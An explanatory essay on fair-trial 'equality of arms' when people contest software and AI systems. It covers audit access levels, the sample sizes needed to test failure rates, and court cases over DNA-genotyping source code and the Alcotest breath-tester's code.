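# Equality of arms between AI developers and those who contest their systems

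## What equality of arms means and what a challenger has to show

Equality of arms is the principle in fair-trial law that each side must be able to present its case without a substantial disadvantage against the other. Disputes about artificial intelligence make this hard to achieve, because the developer (the company or public body that builds a system and makes claims about how it behaves) usually holds the model, records, computing power and staff needed to check those claims. A challenger is anyone outside the developer who disputes or tests a claim, such as a defendant facing evidence that a program produced, a newspaper suing an AI company, a researcher, an auditor or a regulator. Most challengers start with a small part of what the developer has.

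### The principle in court

The usual statement of the rule comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993). Dombo, a Dutch holding company, claimed that its bank had orally agreed at a meeting to raise its credit limit. Only Dombo's managing director and the bank's branch manager had attended. Dutch law at the time barred a party from testifying in its own case. The appeal court treated the director as the company itself and refused to hear him, but it heard the branch manager, and Dombo lost for lack of proof. The European Court found a breach of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing. It said that where private interests oppose each other, each party must have "a reasonable opportunity to present his case", including evidence, without "a substantial disadvantage vis-à-vis his opponent".

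The vote was five to four. Judge Martens, joined by Judge Pettiti, worried that this wording might promise both sides equal chances of success. Martens thought the principle could only be formal, meaning that both parties get the same opportunity to present their case, arguments and evidence. The disagreement matters a good deal when one side owns the AI system, because a rule that lets both parties submit any test results they like is formally equal but doesn't help a party that has no way to run a test. Even the majority did not require equal resources or guarantee a result. It dismissed Dombo's claim for damages because it would not assume that the director's testimony would have won the case.

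Some later breaches are closer to disputes over software. In one example from legalblog.ie's *Equality of Arms [ECHR]*, one party had significantly better access to relevant information. In criminal cases, prosecutors must also disclose all the material evidence they hold, whether it helps or hurts the accused.

Equality of arms binds states and governs court proceedings. It does not oblige a company to let a research group test its model, or to respond to the group's findings. Applying the principle to AI evaluation outside court is therefore an analogy. We can still ask whether the challenger had a fair chance to show that the claim was wrong, but there is no judge to order disclosure or draw conclusions from a refusal.

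### Two rulings on software

The Dutch Council of State (Raad van State), which rules on appeals against government decisions, applied this reasoning to a computer program in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), known as the AERIUS ruling. An environmental group had contested permits for farms near protected peatlands. AERIUS is software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or road will deposit on nature reserves, and regulations obliged officials to use it. The group had plenty of material to work with, since anyone could run AERIUS on a public website, where the government had also posted 190 factsheets explaining the results.

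The court found this insufficient. A partly automated decision was a "black box" to objectors who could not see the choices, data and assumptions behind it, and this could put them in an unequal procedural position. The responsible ministers therefore had to publish those choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and without being asked. Outsiders had to be able to assess the material, or have an expert assess it, and to dispute it with reasons.

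The objectors won one of the disputed points without building a rival model. The government expected average nitrogen deposition to fall from 1,830 moles per hectare a year in 2012 to 1,535 in 2020. Of that drop of 295, about 245 was to come from trends and policies already under way. The objectors pointed out that the measured concentration of ammonia in the air had stopped falling in 2000, although calculated emissions kept going down. The provincial authorities answered that the forecast took this into account, but the judges found nothing in the documents that showed how, and they upheld the objection. A published measurement that did not fit the forecast was enough to oblige the authorities to explain the mismatch. The Council of State ruled similarly in 2018 in a case about a high-voltage power line. Boeve writes in *Inpassingsplan ‘Zuid-West, 380 kV-west’*, a note on that ruling, that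 objectors need only raise doubt about the authority's research data and need not produce a counter-study.

*Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019), a lawyer's commentary on AERIUS, lists ten such gaps. For example, the calculations that justified exempting the smallest sources of nitrogen from any permit were missing, and nobody had explained the assumed share of farms that would close. Benhadi traces the standard to earlier disputes over noise models. In a 2015 case about the Groningen ring road, the minister conceded that an expert could not check the noise study from the published material, which lacked the model's coordinates. The minister argued that the objectors could have made an appointment to look at the data, but the court rejected this defence because the ministry should have supplied the data without being asked.

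The duty in AERIUS refers to choices, data and assumptions, but not to source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. Benhadi's account of a 2014 case suggests that inputs alone can mislead. Someone had entered a correction that the noise rules did not allow, but the software automatically ignored it. A person who read only the input file would have reported an error that had no effect on the result. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions, still count AERIUS among the country's leading cases.

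AERIUS was public software that ministers answered for. A private company will usually claim trade secrecy, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on that defence in February 2025. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The firm argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to explain more than it already had. Its disclosures were puzzling. They consisted of a score that indicated good credit and a statement that the firm had given certain personal data "equal weighting".

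The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU data protection law requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, the Court's press summary). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because a bare formula is not an intelligible explanation. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be more useful. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

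The Dutch duty is owed to everyone and is meant to allow checking, whereas the EU right belongs to the person affected by a decision and is meant to help them understand and contest that one decision. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the customer to receive more, including a list of other scores the firm had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that the customer could verify the firm's account. The Court of Justice did not make such a list part of the explanation. A customer may therefore learn the firm's stated reasons for a bad score but still be unable to tell how often its scores are wrong.

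### Kinds of access

Computer scientists classify testers by what they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives definitions that fit most disputes.

A challenger with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. A researcher who types questions into a chatbot and counts the harmful answers has black-box access. The objectors who ran AERIUS on its website had it too, although the factsheets gave them some further information.

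White-box access lets the challenger inspect and run the system's internals. In a neural network, these are the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the values the network computes as it processes an input). An auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show. In a conventional program, the internals are the source code. Some courts have ordered developers of DNA-matching software to hand over their source code in criminal trials.

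Outside-the-box access covers the information around a system, including training data, documentation, incident records and internal test results. An auditor who finds that a model treats two groups of people differently can look for the cause in the training data. Casper and colleagues, who write mainly about neural networks, also put source code in this class.

The paper describes an intermediate level, "de facto white-box" access, under which an auditor may run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. Even an auditor with full white-box access needs information from outside the model, because an auditor cannot learn from the weights which tests the developer ran before release or which results it set aside.

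### What a challenger may lack

Challengers mention lack of access more than any other shortage. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked for public comment on AI accountability, commenters named the inability to reach system components as one of the chief barriers. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) lists documentation, data, code and models as the minimum that independent evaluators will sometimes need. It adds that they may need information about governance, such as how a company decides to deploy or modify a system. AERIUS showed that this kind of information is a separate need, because the objectors had the program but lacked the reasoning behind it.

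A challenger with both may still be unable to use them. Tests require compute, meaning processing power or paid use of the model, so a developer that sets the price or limits the number of requests also limits how large a test can be. Time is also limited, because courts set deadlines for appeals and a company may open a model to outsiders only days before its release. Expertise is scarce and expensive. The Groningen objectors could have done little with the coordinates without hiring an acoustics expert, and the Vienna court had to appoint its own expert to work out what an adequate explanation would contain.

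The remaining shortages are legal. Testers who break a service's terms of use to probe it risk losing their account or being sued, and without some protection they may decide not to test it. Testers who sign a contract to get better access may give up the right to publish, or agree to let the developer redact their report. Readers of such a report cannot easily tell whether the testers found no problems or the developer removed them.

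### What refutes which claim

How much each of these shortages matters depends on what the developer has claimed. One person with an ordinary account can disprove some claims, but disproving others requires the company's files.

One counterexample disproves the claim that "the system never does X". Black-box access is enough to find one, if the challenger keeps a record that shows the output is genuine. White-box access makes the search faster, because an auditor can calculate which changes to an input make the failure more likely. An unsuccessful search proves little because, as Casper and colleagues note, there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers must guess which ones are relevant.

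To refute the claim that a system does X at most once in N uses, a challenger must sample its uses and count how often X happens, to show that the rate is higher than claimed. A single counterexample is not enough, because the claim allows for some failures.

"The system cannot do X" looks like a "never" claim, and a single success would refute it, but getting that success can be difficult. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester used poor instructions, gave it no tools or stopped too early. Elicitation is the effort put into drawing out what a model can or will do, and a negative result is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, told NTIA that auditors need the resources to simulate what a malicious actor could do with stolen weights. An auditor with fewer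 resources can report only that the model did not do X in their tests.

"Our process was Y" is a claim about what people did, so querying the model gives little evidence about whether it is true. A developer may state, for example, that it removed certain data before training or that a safety team approved the release. Only records can confirm or refute such statements. The Dutch authorities made this kind of claim when they answered that the forecast took the ammonia measurements into account, as did Dun & Bradstreet when it claimed equal weighting.

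### How many trials a rate takes

The price of contesting a rate follows from elementary probability. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of every other use. It gets through one trial without a failure with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure in n trials is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A challenger who wants a 95% chance of seeing a failure needs (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, n is about 3/p. If p is 1 in 100,000, the challenger needs about 300,000 trials.

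The cost of 300,000 trials depends on what each trial involves. If each is a short chatbot exchange that uses 2,000 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill), the test uses 600 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that costs about $6,000, which a university group or a newspaper could pay. If each trial is instead a task in which the model works as an agent, running programs and correcting its own mistakes, the test costs $1.5 million at an illustrative $5 a task. It would also take 34 years if each task took an hour and the challenger could run only one at a time.

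Even then, one observed failure would not refute a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000. If the claim were exactly true, 300,000 trials would produce three failures on average. The calculation gives the number of trials needed to catch the system failing at all, which is what a challenger to a "never" claim wants. To contest the rate, the challenger has to distinguish the claimed rate p₀ from a worse true rate p₁. With the normal approximation, and at rates this low, the number of trials is about

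n = (1.645 √p₀ + 0.842 √p₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The constant 1.645 is for a one-sided test with a 5% risk of rejecting the developer's claim if it is true. The constant 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the worse rate if it is real. With these constants, telling a true rate of 2 in 100,000 from a claimed 1 in 100,000 takes about 800,000 trials. The challenger would expect 8 failures if the claim were true and 16 if the true rate were double, and would reject the claim at 13 or more failures.

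| What the challenger wants to do | Trials | Cost at 2 cents a trial | Cost at $5 a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| See at least one failure when p is 1 in 1,000 (95% chance) | 3,000 | $60 | $15,000 |
| See at least one failure when p is 1 in 100,000 (95% chance) | 300,000 | $6,000 | $1.5 million |
| Tell 2 in 100,000 from a claimed 1 in 100,000 | 800,000 | $16,000 | $4 million |

These figures cover only the running of the trials. A person or program must also decide which of the 800,000 outputs are failures, and when real failures are this rare, even a low error rate in that judgement can produce more false failures than real ones. The trials must also resemble the uses that the claim is about. A targeted search finds failures far sooner than random sampling and is the right way to disprove a claim that a system never fails, but the share of failures among inputs chosen to cause them doesn't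 measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. A developer can always reply that the challenger's prompts were not typical, and a challenger who has never seen typical prompts will struggle to answer.

The developer, by contrast, already holds the usage logs. A service with 10 million uses a day (again an illustrative number) passes 300,000 uses in about 43 minutes, and at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 it produces around 100 failures a day. The developer still has to find them, and privacy rules may limit who can read the logs. But its customers have already paid for the trials, which are typical of real use by definition. A challenger who obtained a random sample of 800,000 logged uses would pay only for reading them.

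## DNA-matching software in criminal trials

Probabilistic genotyping uses statistical software to interpret DNA samples that mix genetic material from several people or contain very little of it. Prosecutors use the results to link defendants to guns, masks and clothing. Companies and public crime laboratories develop the software, and the defendants who challenge it often receive its results without the means to check how it reached them.

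### Mixed samples and likelihood ratios

A DNA profile records the variants, called alleles, that a person carries at a set of locations (loci) on the genome. Everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent, which appear as peaks on a laboratory chart. A sample from one person has one or two peaks per locus, so an analyst can compare it directly with a suspect's profile. A sample from a gun that three people have handled may have up to six, though often fewer because people share alleles. Faint alleles can also go missing (drop-out), stray DNA fragments can add peaks (drop-in), and the process of copying the DNA leaves small false peaks, known as stutter, beside the real ones. As a result, an analyst often can't tell which alleles are present or how many people contributed.

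A genotyping program calculates how probable the observed data would be under competing explanations. It reports a likelihood ratio,

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd),

where E is the data, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the defendant contributed to the sample, and Hd is the defence hypothesis that an unknown person did so instead. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution and a ratio below 1 supports the defence.

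The program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies the ratios. If the ratios at three loci are 4, 5 and 0.1, their product is 2, which New York City's laboratory would have described as "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis. Without the third locus, the product is 20, or "moderate" support.

A likelihood ratio of 156 means that the DNA data are 156 times as probable if the defendant contributed as if he didn't. It is not the odds that the DNA came from him. If 1,000 people, including the defendant, were equally likely to have left the DNA before the test was considered, that ratio raises the probability that it was him from 0.1% to about 13.5%.

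The programmers have to decide how often alleles drop out or drop in, how common each allele is in the population, and how much use to make of peak heights. Most programs also assume that the contributors are unrelated. These choices can change the result greatly. In a Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Foley*, three methods gave match statistics of 13,000, 23 million and 189 billion for the same minor contributor to a mixture. The highest figure came from the program TrueAllele. Its developer attributed the gap to how much of the data each method used, since the other two ignored peak heights. The gap did not come from a coding error, so a defendant who wanted to dispute the 189 billion would have had to dispute the model.

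### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011 until the start of 2017. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that a state panel had unanimously recommended FST in 2010 without access to its source code. The laboratory refused to show defendants the code, saying it was proprietary.

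That changed with the federal gun case *United States v. Johnson*. Police had found two guns behind a refrigerator in a Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying. FST gave a ratio of 156 for the DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that in July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled the source code relevant, at least to a hearing on whether to admit the DNA evidence. She was the first judge to make the laboratory hand it over, but her protective order barred the defence from sharing or discussing it.

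Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a forensics consultancy in Ohio, reviewed the code for the defence. He found a function that the laboratory had not mentioned in its publications or sworn testimony about FST. At each locus, the function added up the frequencies of the observed alleles in each of four reference populations. If the total reached 97% in any of them, the program dropped the locus from the calculation, whether the locus helped or hurt the defendant. The output did not show that it had been dropped.

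The laboratory appears to have added the function after its validation study, a test on samples of known composition, which would explain why the study did not reveal it. Soon after FST went into use in April 2011, staff discovered a mathematical problem that could skew results. They took the program offline, rewrote parts of it and ran what they called a "performance check". They resumed casework that summer without repeating the full validation or informing the state commission. Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, later said the commission did not need to approve the change because it did not affect the program's methodology.

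Adams could say very little of this in public. In September 2017 ProPublica asked Caproni to lift her order, and she did so the next month, as it reports in *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. By then Johnson had pleaded guilty and been sentenced to 28 months. The laboratory did not oppose the motion, but its general counsel wrote that it still stood behind the science in FST. The laboratory called Adams's criticisms stylistic and said it had moved to another program, STRmix, because FBI standards had changed.

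Once the code was public, outsiders could measure the function's effect. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, a 2019 paper by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, compared FST's results with the function switched on and off, using the laboratory's 439 validation mixtures. The co-authors include Adams and staff of two public defender organisations. The function dropped data from 104 mixtures (23.7%). In 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed DNA to the mixture, the function changed the verbal description of the evidence 36 times.

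Matthews and colleagues also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed, making 28,000 comparisons. They conclude from a plot of all the ratios that the function skewed results towards implicating innocent people. Their table of verbal categories supports this less clearly. It shows 23 false inclusions with the function on and 23 with it off, since five comparisons became false inclusions when the function was on and five others stopped being false inclusions. The figures undermine the laboratory's defence that the change was too minor to report, because discarding data in almost a quarter of samples changes the method. They are weaker evidence that FST systematically overstated guilt, a claim courts later repeated.

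### *State v. Pickett*

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, considered the terms on which Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh, would show the code for its TrueAllele software. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group of people, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers chased and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Prosecutors charged Pickett with murder.

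Conventional DNA analysis identified Pickett as the main contributor to two specimens from the mask. The swabs from the guns did not meet the criteria for that kind of analysis, so the State sent the data to Cybergenetics. TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on the revolver and the mask, but did not link Ferrara to any sample.

No New Jersey court had yet ruled on TrueAllele, and prosecutors asked for a hearing under the Frye test. The test, named after a 1923 case, allows novel scientific evidence only if the relevant scientific field generally accepts the method behind it. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, which developed TrueAllele, testified for the State for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of how the company had developed, tested and corrected the software.

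Cybergenetics offered to let an expert view its code on a company computer, under supervision and video surveillance, at a time and place the company chose. The expert could take notes only by hand and would have to surrender them afterwards. A breach of confidentiality would bring an automatic fine of $1 million. The company later dropped some terms, including the surrender of notes, but the State still wanted automatic liability of $1 million, even for negligence, and $3 million of insurance.

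Adams, again the defence's expert, objected that he would be unable to compile or run the program. He also needed to consult specialists in biology and statistics during the review, which a ban on email would prevent. Perlin himself said TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code and estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

After at least seven postponements for negotiations, the trial judge refused the defence's request in June 2020. He noted that the State was willing to let the expert view the code at the prosecutor's office and take notes.

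The Appellate Division reversed this in February 2021. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the code, along with records of its testing, design, bugs and changes, under a protective order. In deciding whether the defendant has shown that need, a judge should consider:

- whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including how far expert testimony supports it;
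- how specific the request is;
- how the court can safeguard the company's intellectual property;
- any other relevant facts particular to the case.

The appeal court found that Pickett had met this standard. Adams had supplied a 24-page declaration explaining what he needed and why, whereas the defence in an earlier case about ballistics software had put nothing concrete in the record. Given Perlin's eight-and-a-half-year estimate, the judges also thought that reading the code with pen and paper could not be a meaningful review. They sent the case back with instructions to order disclosure under suitable protection and then finish the Frye hearing.

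Much of the case depended on which scientific fields had to accept TrueAllele. If only forensic DNA analysts had to accept it, the State could point to published studies and years of use. The court held that computer science was also a relevant field, because a sound statistical method can be programmed incorrectly. None of the State's evidence addressed whether the code carried out the method correctly.

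### The developers' objections

Perlin and the State argued that validation studies had already shown that TrueAllele worked. Its developer and crime laboratories had carried out 36 such studies since 2009. The main American guidelines for validating such programs call for testing but do not require code review. Code that looks correct can still produce wrong results, so it makes sense to test the program on samples of known composition.

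The judges were unimpressed by the testing because Perlin had written or co-written six of the seven studies in peer-reviewed journals and advised on the other. Upturn, a technology policy group that filed a brief, pointed out that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the State cited, which was a serious objection given what had happened with FST.

The court also argued that validation works less well for genotyping than for a breath test. A laboratory can compare a breath reading with the alcohol in a blood sample, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. This is only partly right. If a program's ratios are correct, their average among people who did not contribute is 1, because

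Σ Pr(E | Hd) × [Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)] = Σ Pr(E | Hp) = 1,

where the sum runs over all the data that could arise under Hd. It follows that no more than 1 in k of these people should receive a ratio of k or higher. A laboratory that finds ratios above 1,000 for 1 in 100 innocent people knows that something is wrong.

The FST study compared 439 mixtures with 1,246 people who had not contributed to them, making about 547,000 comparisons. These are enough to check ratios in the thousands, but far too few to check the ratio of 66 million in Johnson's case. For ratios that large, everyone has to rely on the model and the code.

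The best evidence for testing comes from STRmix, a competing program developed by public forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia. Several of the outside briefs in *Pickett* cited errors in STRmix as proof that code review works. Less than two weeks after the ruling, the STRmix team (2021) published a correction, reporting that developers and users had found 14 coding errors since the program's release, none of them through code review. They found three by noticing odd results and the other eleven by recalculating intermediate steps separately and comparing the answers. Outside experts had inspected the code three times and missed errors that were present at the time.

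The briefs also claimed that an error in Queensland, Australia, produced false results in 60 criminal cases. According to the STRmix team, laboratory analysts found the error in ordinary use and reissued statements in 24 cases. The changes were minor, and the laboratory made them before the cases reached court. In the murder case that attracted press attention, the likelihood ratio stayed the same.

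The Appellate Division's opinion is inconsistent about how the errors in STRmix were found. In the introduction, the court says that analysts discovered them after a court forced the disclosure of the program's code, but it later accepts that testing found them first. The ruling therefore depends more on the FST example than it appears to.

The correction doesn't show that outsiders can check the program without its code. A user can recalculate an intermediate step only if the program displays it or someone has documented how it works. A defendant who receives only a final ratio cannot do this. In the FST case, Adams found the function by reviewing the code, and Matthews and colleagues then measured its effect by running the program. Both needed access that the laboratory had refused for years. This suggests that the right to compile and run the code, which Adams had asked for in *Pickett*,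 is more useful than the right to read it.

Perlin also objected on commercial grounds, saying that at least ten groups had developed similar software and that competitors would profit from TrueAllele's code. The court accepted that the code was a trade secret but saw no reason why a protective order could not keep it safe. The defence's draft order barred access for anyone with a commercial interest in a competing product and allowed civil and criminal sanctions for a breach. The federal court for Northern California, which hears some of the largest patent disputes in the world, has a model order that imposes no automatic financial liability. The STRmix team, working in the same market, offers its code to defence experts under a confidentiality agreement. TrueAllele could probably stay competitive under similar terms.

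The State also relied on rulings from eighteen courts that had refused defendants independent access to TrueAllele's code. The Appellate Division traced many of these decisions to *Foley*, decided in 2012, when only two studies had been published, both co-written by Perlin. Later courts cited *Foley* without looking further, which the judges called a "house of cards". New Jersey's Supreme Court has since taken a similar view of fingerprint evidence, a much older technique. In 2026 it ordered a full hearing on the reliability of that evidence, as Criminal Legal News reported in *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*. A century of acceptance by courts was not enough to avoid a hearing, and the federal rulings the State cited predated newer evidence on error rates.

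### After *Pickett*

On 16 February 2021, the day the STRmix correction appeared, prosecutors asked the Appellate Division to reconsider its ruling. They argued that the opinion had "relied on incorrect information" and overlooked competent evidence, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). The ruling remained an authority in New Jersey, where trial courts were still citing it in 2025.

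TrueAllele's code was also being examined elsewhere. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) describes a defence team that could at first only view the code and take notes with pen and paper, but later won an electronic copy it could run and test.

The Appellate Division extended its reasoning to facial recognition in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Police investigating an armed robbery in New Jersey sent an image from security footage to the New York Police Department, whose facial recognition search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs. The court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the search and the system, including its error rates. The police had used the match only as a lead, but the defence needed the information to challenge the identifications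 that followed.

Defence experts were able to inspect STRmix in a later New Jersey murder case, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025). Prosecutors had charged Caneiro with killing a couple and their two children in 2018. By the time of the hearing, New Jersey had replaced the Frye test in criminal cases with a broader one. Under the new test, a judge weighs whether a method is generally accepted, whether it can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rates and the standards that govern it. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the Superior Court found STRmix reliable and admitted the evidence.

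Adams had three days with the code in November 2022 but could not build a working copy. He asked for missing documents and received them, but he still lacked a licence file. The judge found that Adams had not sought further help from the developers or told the court, and that the problem became known only through his report, dated July 2023. Another defence expert, Paul Martin, had similar trouble with a later version, contacted the developers and got it fixed. Martin thought the code was professional and well written, but he had only skimmed most of it and did not run it, because the defence had not hired him to do more.

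The defence argued that STRmix should have to meet the engineering standards for safety-critical systems, which call for independent checks throughout development. The court replied that no regulator or rule treated STRmix as such a system. Like the Appellate Division in *Pickett*, it accepted that computer science was a relevant field, but it gave more weight to whether the program's results were reliable than to whether the developers had written their design documents in the right order. The State of New Jersey had likewise argued in its brief that the volume of testing on known samples "truly speaks for itself".

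Mats Heimdahl, who had co-written one of the *Pickett* briefs, also testified for Caneiro. The judge gave his evidence little weight, partly because cross-examination had shown that his earlier account of the STRmix errors, taken from a newspaper, was inaccurate. None of the defence experts could identify a specific fault in the code that made its results unreliable. The defence had obtained the access that Pickett's lawyers had sought, but it had not paid for a full review, and the judge counted the gaps in its experts' work against it.

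## Breath-test machines whose code was fully reviewed

Police breath testers estimate a driver's blood alcohol from a breath sample. In most of the United States, a reading of 0.08% is enough by itself to convict, so drivers have good reason to dispute the machine. Drivers in New Jersey, Minnesota and Massachusetts obtained the source code, and their experts argued in court about specific faults, a stage the defence in *Caneiro* never reached. Courts in all three states still found the machines generally reliable, though each attached conditions or exceptions.

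### *State v. Chun*

In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court decided a challenge by twenty drivers to the Alcotest 7110, a breath-test machine made by Draeger. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with an infrared sensor and once with a fuel cell, in which alcohol produces an electric current. A driver normally blows twice, which gives four readings. If these agree closely enough, the machine reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.079 becomes 0.07.

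Draeger at first refused to disclose the code under any circumstances and declined to join the case. Michael Patrick King, a retired judge appointed by the court to hear the evidence, went ahead without the company. After four months of hearings, he reported in February 2007 that the machine was generally reliable. His evidence on its operation came from black-box tests on samples of known strength. When Draeger then asked to join the case, the Supreme Court ordered a review of the code. The judges saw "considerable force" in the argument that a machine that keeps giving the right answer must be working, but they thought the drivers' constitutional rights required more than that.

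The New Jersey Supreme Court wanted one independent software company to do the review. The two sides could not agree on one, so the drivers hired Base One Technologies and Draeger hired SysTest Labs. The court limited the question to whether the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests, and allowed 90 days for the expert report. The two companies reached different conclusions, and King heard ten more days of testimony. He issued his second report in November 2007, just over six months after the court's order.

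The drivers' expert reported thousands of programming errors. Lint, a program that scans code for suspicious constructions, found three error lines for every five lines of code, according to a defence summary reposted by the blogger djtechnocrat (2009). *Seeking the Source* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the machine also ignored a measurement error unless it occurred 32 times in a row. The defence lawyers' *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code* says that SysTest, Draeger's own reviewer, agreed that the code was poorly written and followed no defined standard. The security specialist Schneier called the code "terrible" in *Software Problems with a Breath Alcohol Detector*.

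The court cared less about the code's quality than about whether a defect could change a result. It examined four main complaints and decided that only one described a defect that could produce a wrong report.

### The lost reading

The fault appears only when the readings from a driver's first two breaths disagree and the machine requires a third. The program then has six readings to compare, but the programmer had set aside enough memory for four. Writing more values than the reserved memory can hold is called a buffer overflow. In the Alcotest, it altered the program's copy of the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that reading was the lowest, the program reported the next lowest instead.

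Suppose that a driver produces these readings:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| Second | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.083 | 0.082 |

1. The four readings from the first two breaths average 0.092. At this level, the software accepted readings up to 0.01 from the average. The first infrared reading is too far away, so the machine asks for a third breath.
2. The second and third breaths agree with each other. Their readings average 0.081, and all four lie within 0.003 of that.
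3. The lowest of these four is 0.079. The correct result is therefore 0.07, which is under the limit.
4. The overflow has altered the stored 0.079. The program takes 0.081 as the lowest reading and reports 0.08, which is enough to convict.

The defence examined the code, although Bellovin and colleagues imply otherwise when they suggest that it might have found this fault if given access. The opinion credits the discovery to Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller. Brian Shaffer, a Draeger programmer, then admitted introducing the error. Black-box tests would probably have missed it, because repeated samples of the same solution rarely disagree enough to trigger a third test.

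Because the printed report still showed all six readings correctly, the court did not exclude every three-breath test, an option King had suggested. It instead ordered prosecutors to recalculate each result with a worksheet based on a formula by Shaffer.

### Two disputed calculations

Both reviewers missed another routine, which compensated for ageing fuel cells. Shaffer revealed it near the end of his testimony. An old cell reacts more slowly, so the machine stops measuring before the reaction is complete and the reading comes out too low. When the machine detected this in a control test, it raised the driver's fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the two sensors' readings. If the infrared reading was 0.083 and the fuel-cell reading 0.079, the correction could raise the fuel-cell reading to 0.080, the legal limit.

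The drivers said the routine disproved Draeger's claim that the two measurements were "completely independent". The court agreed that the routine weakened this marketing claim, but it still accepted the correction because it made up for part of a real loss. The court also rejected the suspicion that the software always raised the fuel-cell reading towards the infrared one, because the fuel-cell reading was higher in many tests. However, two software companies had examined the code for a court, and neither had noticed the routine, even though it changed evidence.

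The other dispute was about averaging. The infrared sensor produces a reading every quarter of a second. The program averaged the first two readings, then averaged that result with the third, and so on, so the last reading counts for half of the final figure and the one before it for a quarter. (Bellovin and colleagues mistakenly say that the first reading counts most.) With readings of 0.060, 0.070, 0.078 and 0.080, an ordinary average is 0.072 and the program's figure is about 0.076. The drivers objected that this inflated the result. The court replied that the last part of a breath comes from deepest in the lungs and best reflects the blood. The program's figure also stays below the final reading whenever the readings keep rising, as they do in this example.

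### A doubled tolerance

One of the most serious problems in the case was a deliberate setting, and King had addressed it before the drivers saw any code. New Jersey had long required a driver's breath results to fall within 0.01 of each other. In 2003 a trial judge misdescribed this tolerance, doubling it. The head of the state's forensic laboratory knew the description was mathematically wrong, but the State had Draeger reprogram the machine to match it, partly to avoid criticism that the machine required third breaths too often.

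The court gave an example with readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, which average 0.086. The doubled tolerance allowed readings from 0.076 to 0.096, so the machine would have reported 0.08 without requiring another breath. Under the proper limits of 0.081 to 0.091, the reading of 0.080 is too low and the test is invalid.

Stored results from two parts of the state showed that third breaths had almost disappeared where police used the reprogrammed version. A State expert estimated that the proper tolerance would require extra samples from about 5% more drivers. The doubled tolerance had also hidden the overflow, because it could occur only with a third breath. King saw no problem for the pending cases, but the Supreme Court disagreed and ruled that two-breath results outside the proper tolerance could not be used to prove that a driver was over the legal limit.

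The court admitted the remaining results because the machine measured known samples accurately and its other design choices mostly favoured drivers. It reports the lowest acceptable reading, rounds down, and uses a conversion from breath to blood that underestimates most people's alcohol level. The judges also ordered the State to:

- recalibrate machines every six months instead of every year;
- turn an error detector back on, although most of the experts thought that without it the machine would freeze and not print a wrong result;
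- have the software version printed on each report, and give detailed public notice of later changes;
- hand over twelve documents about calibration and test solutions in every case.

Draeger had to offer defence lawyers training on the machine, but the court imposed no programming standard.

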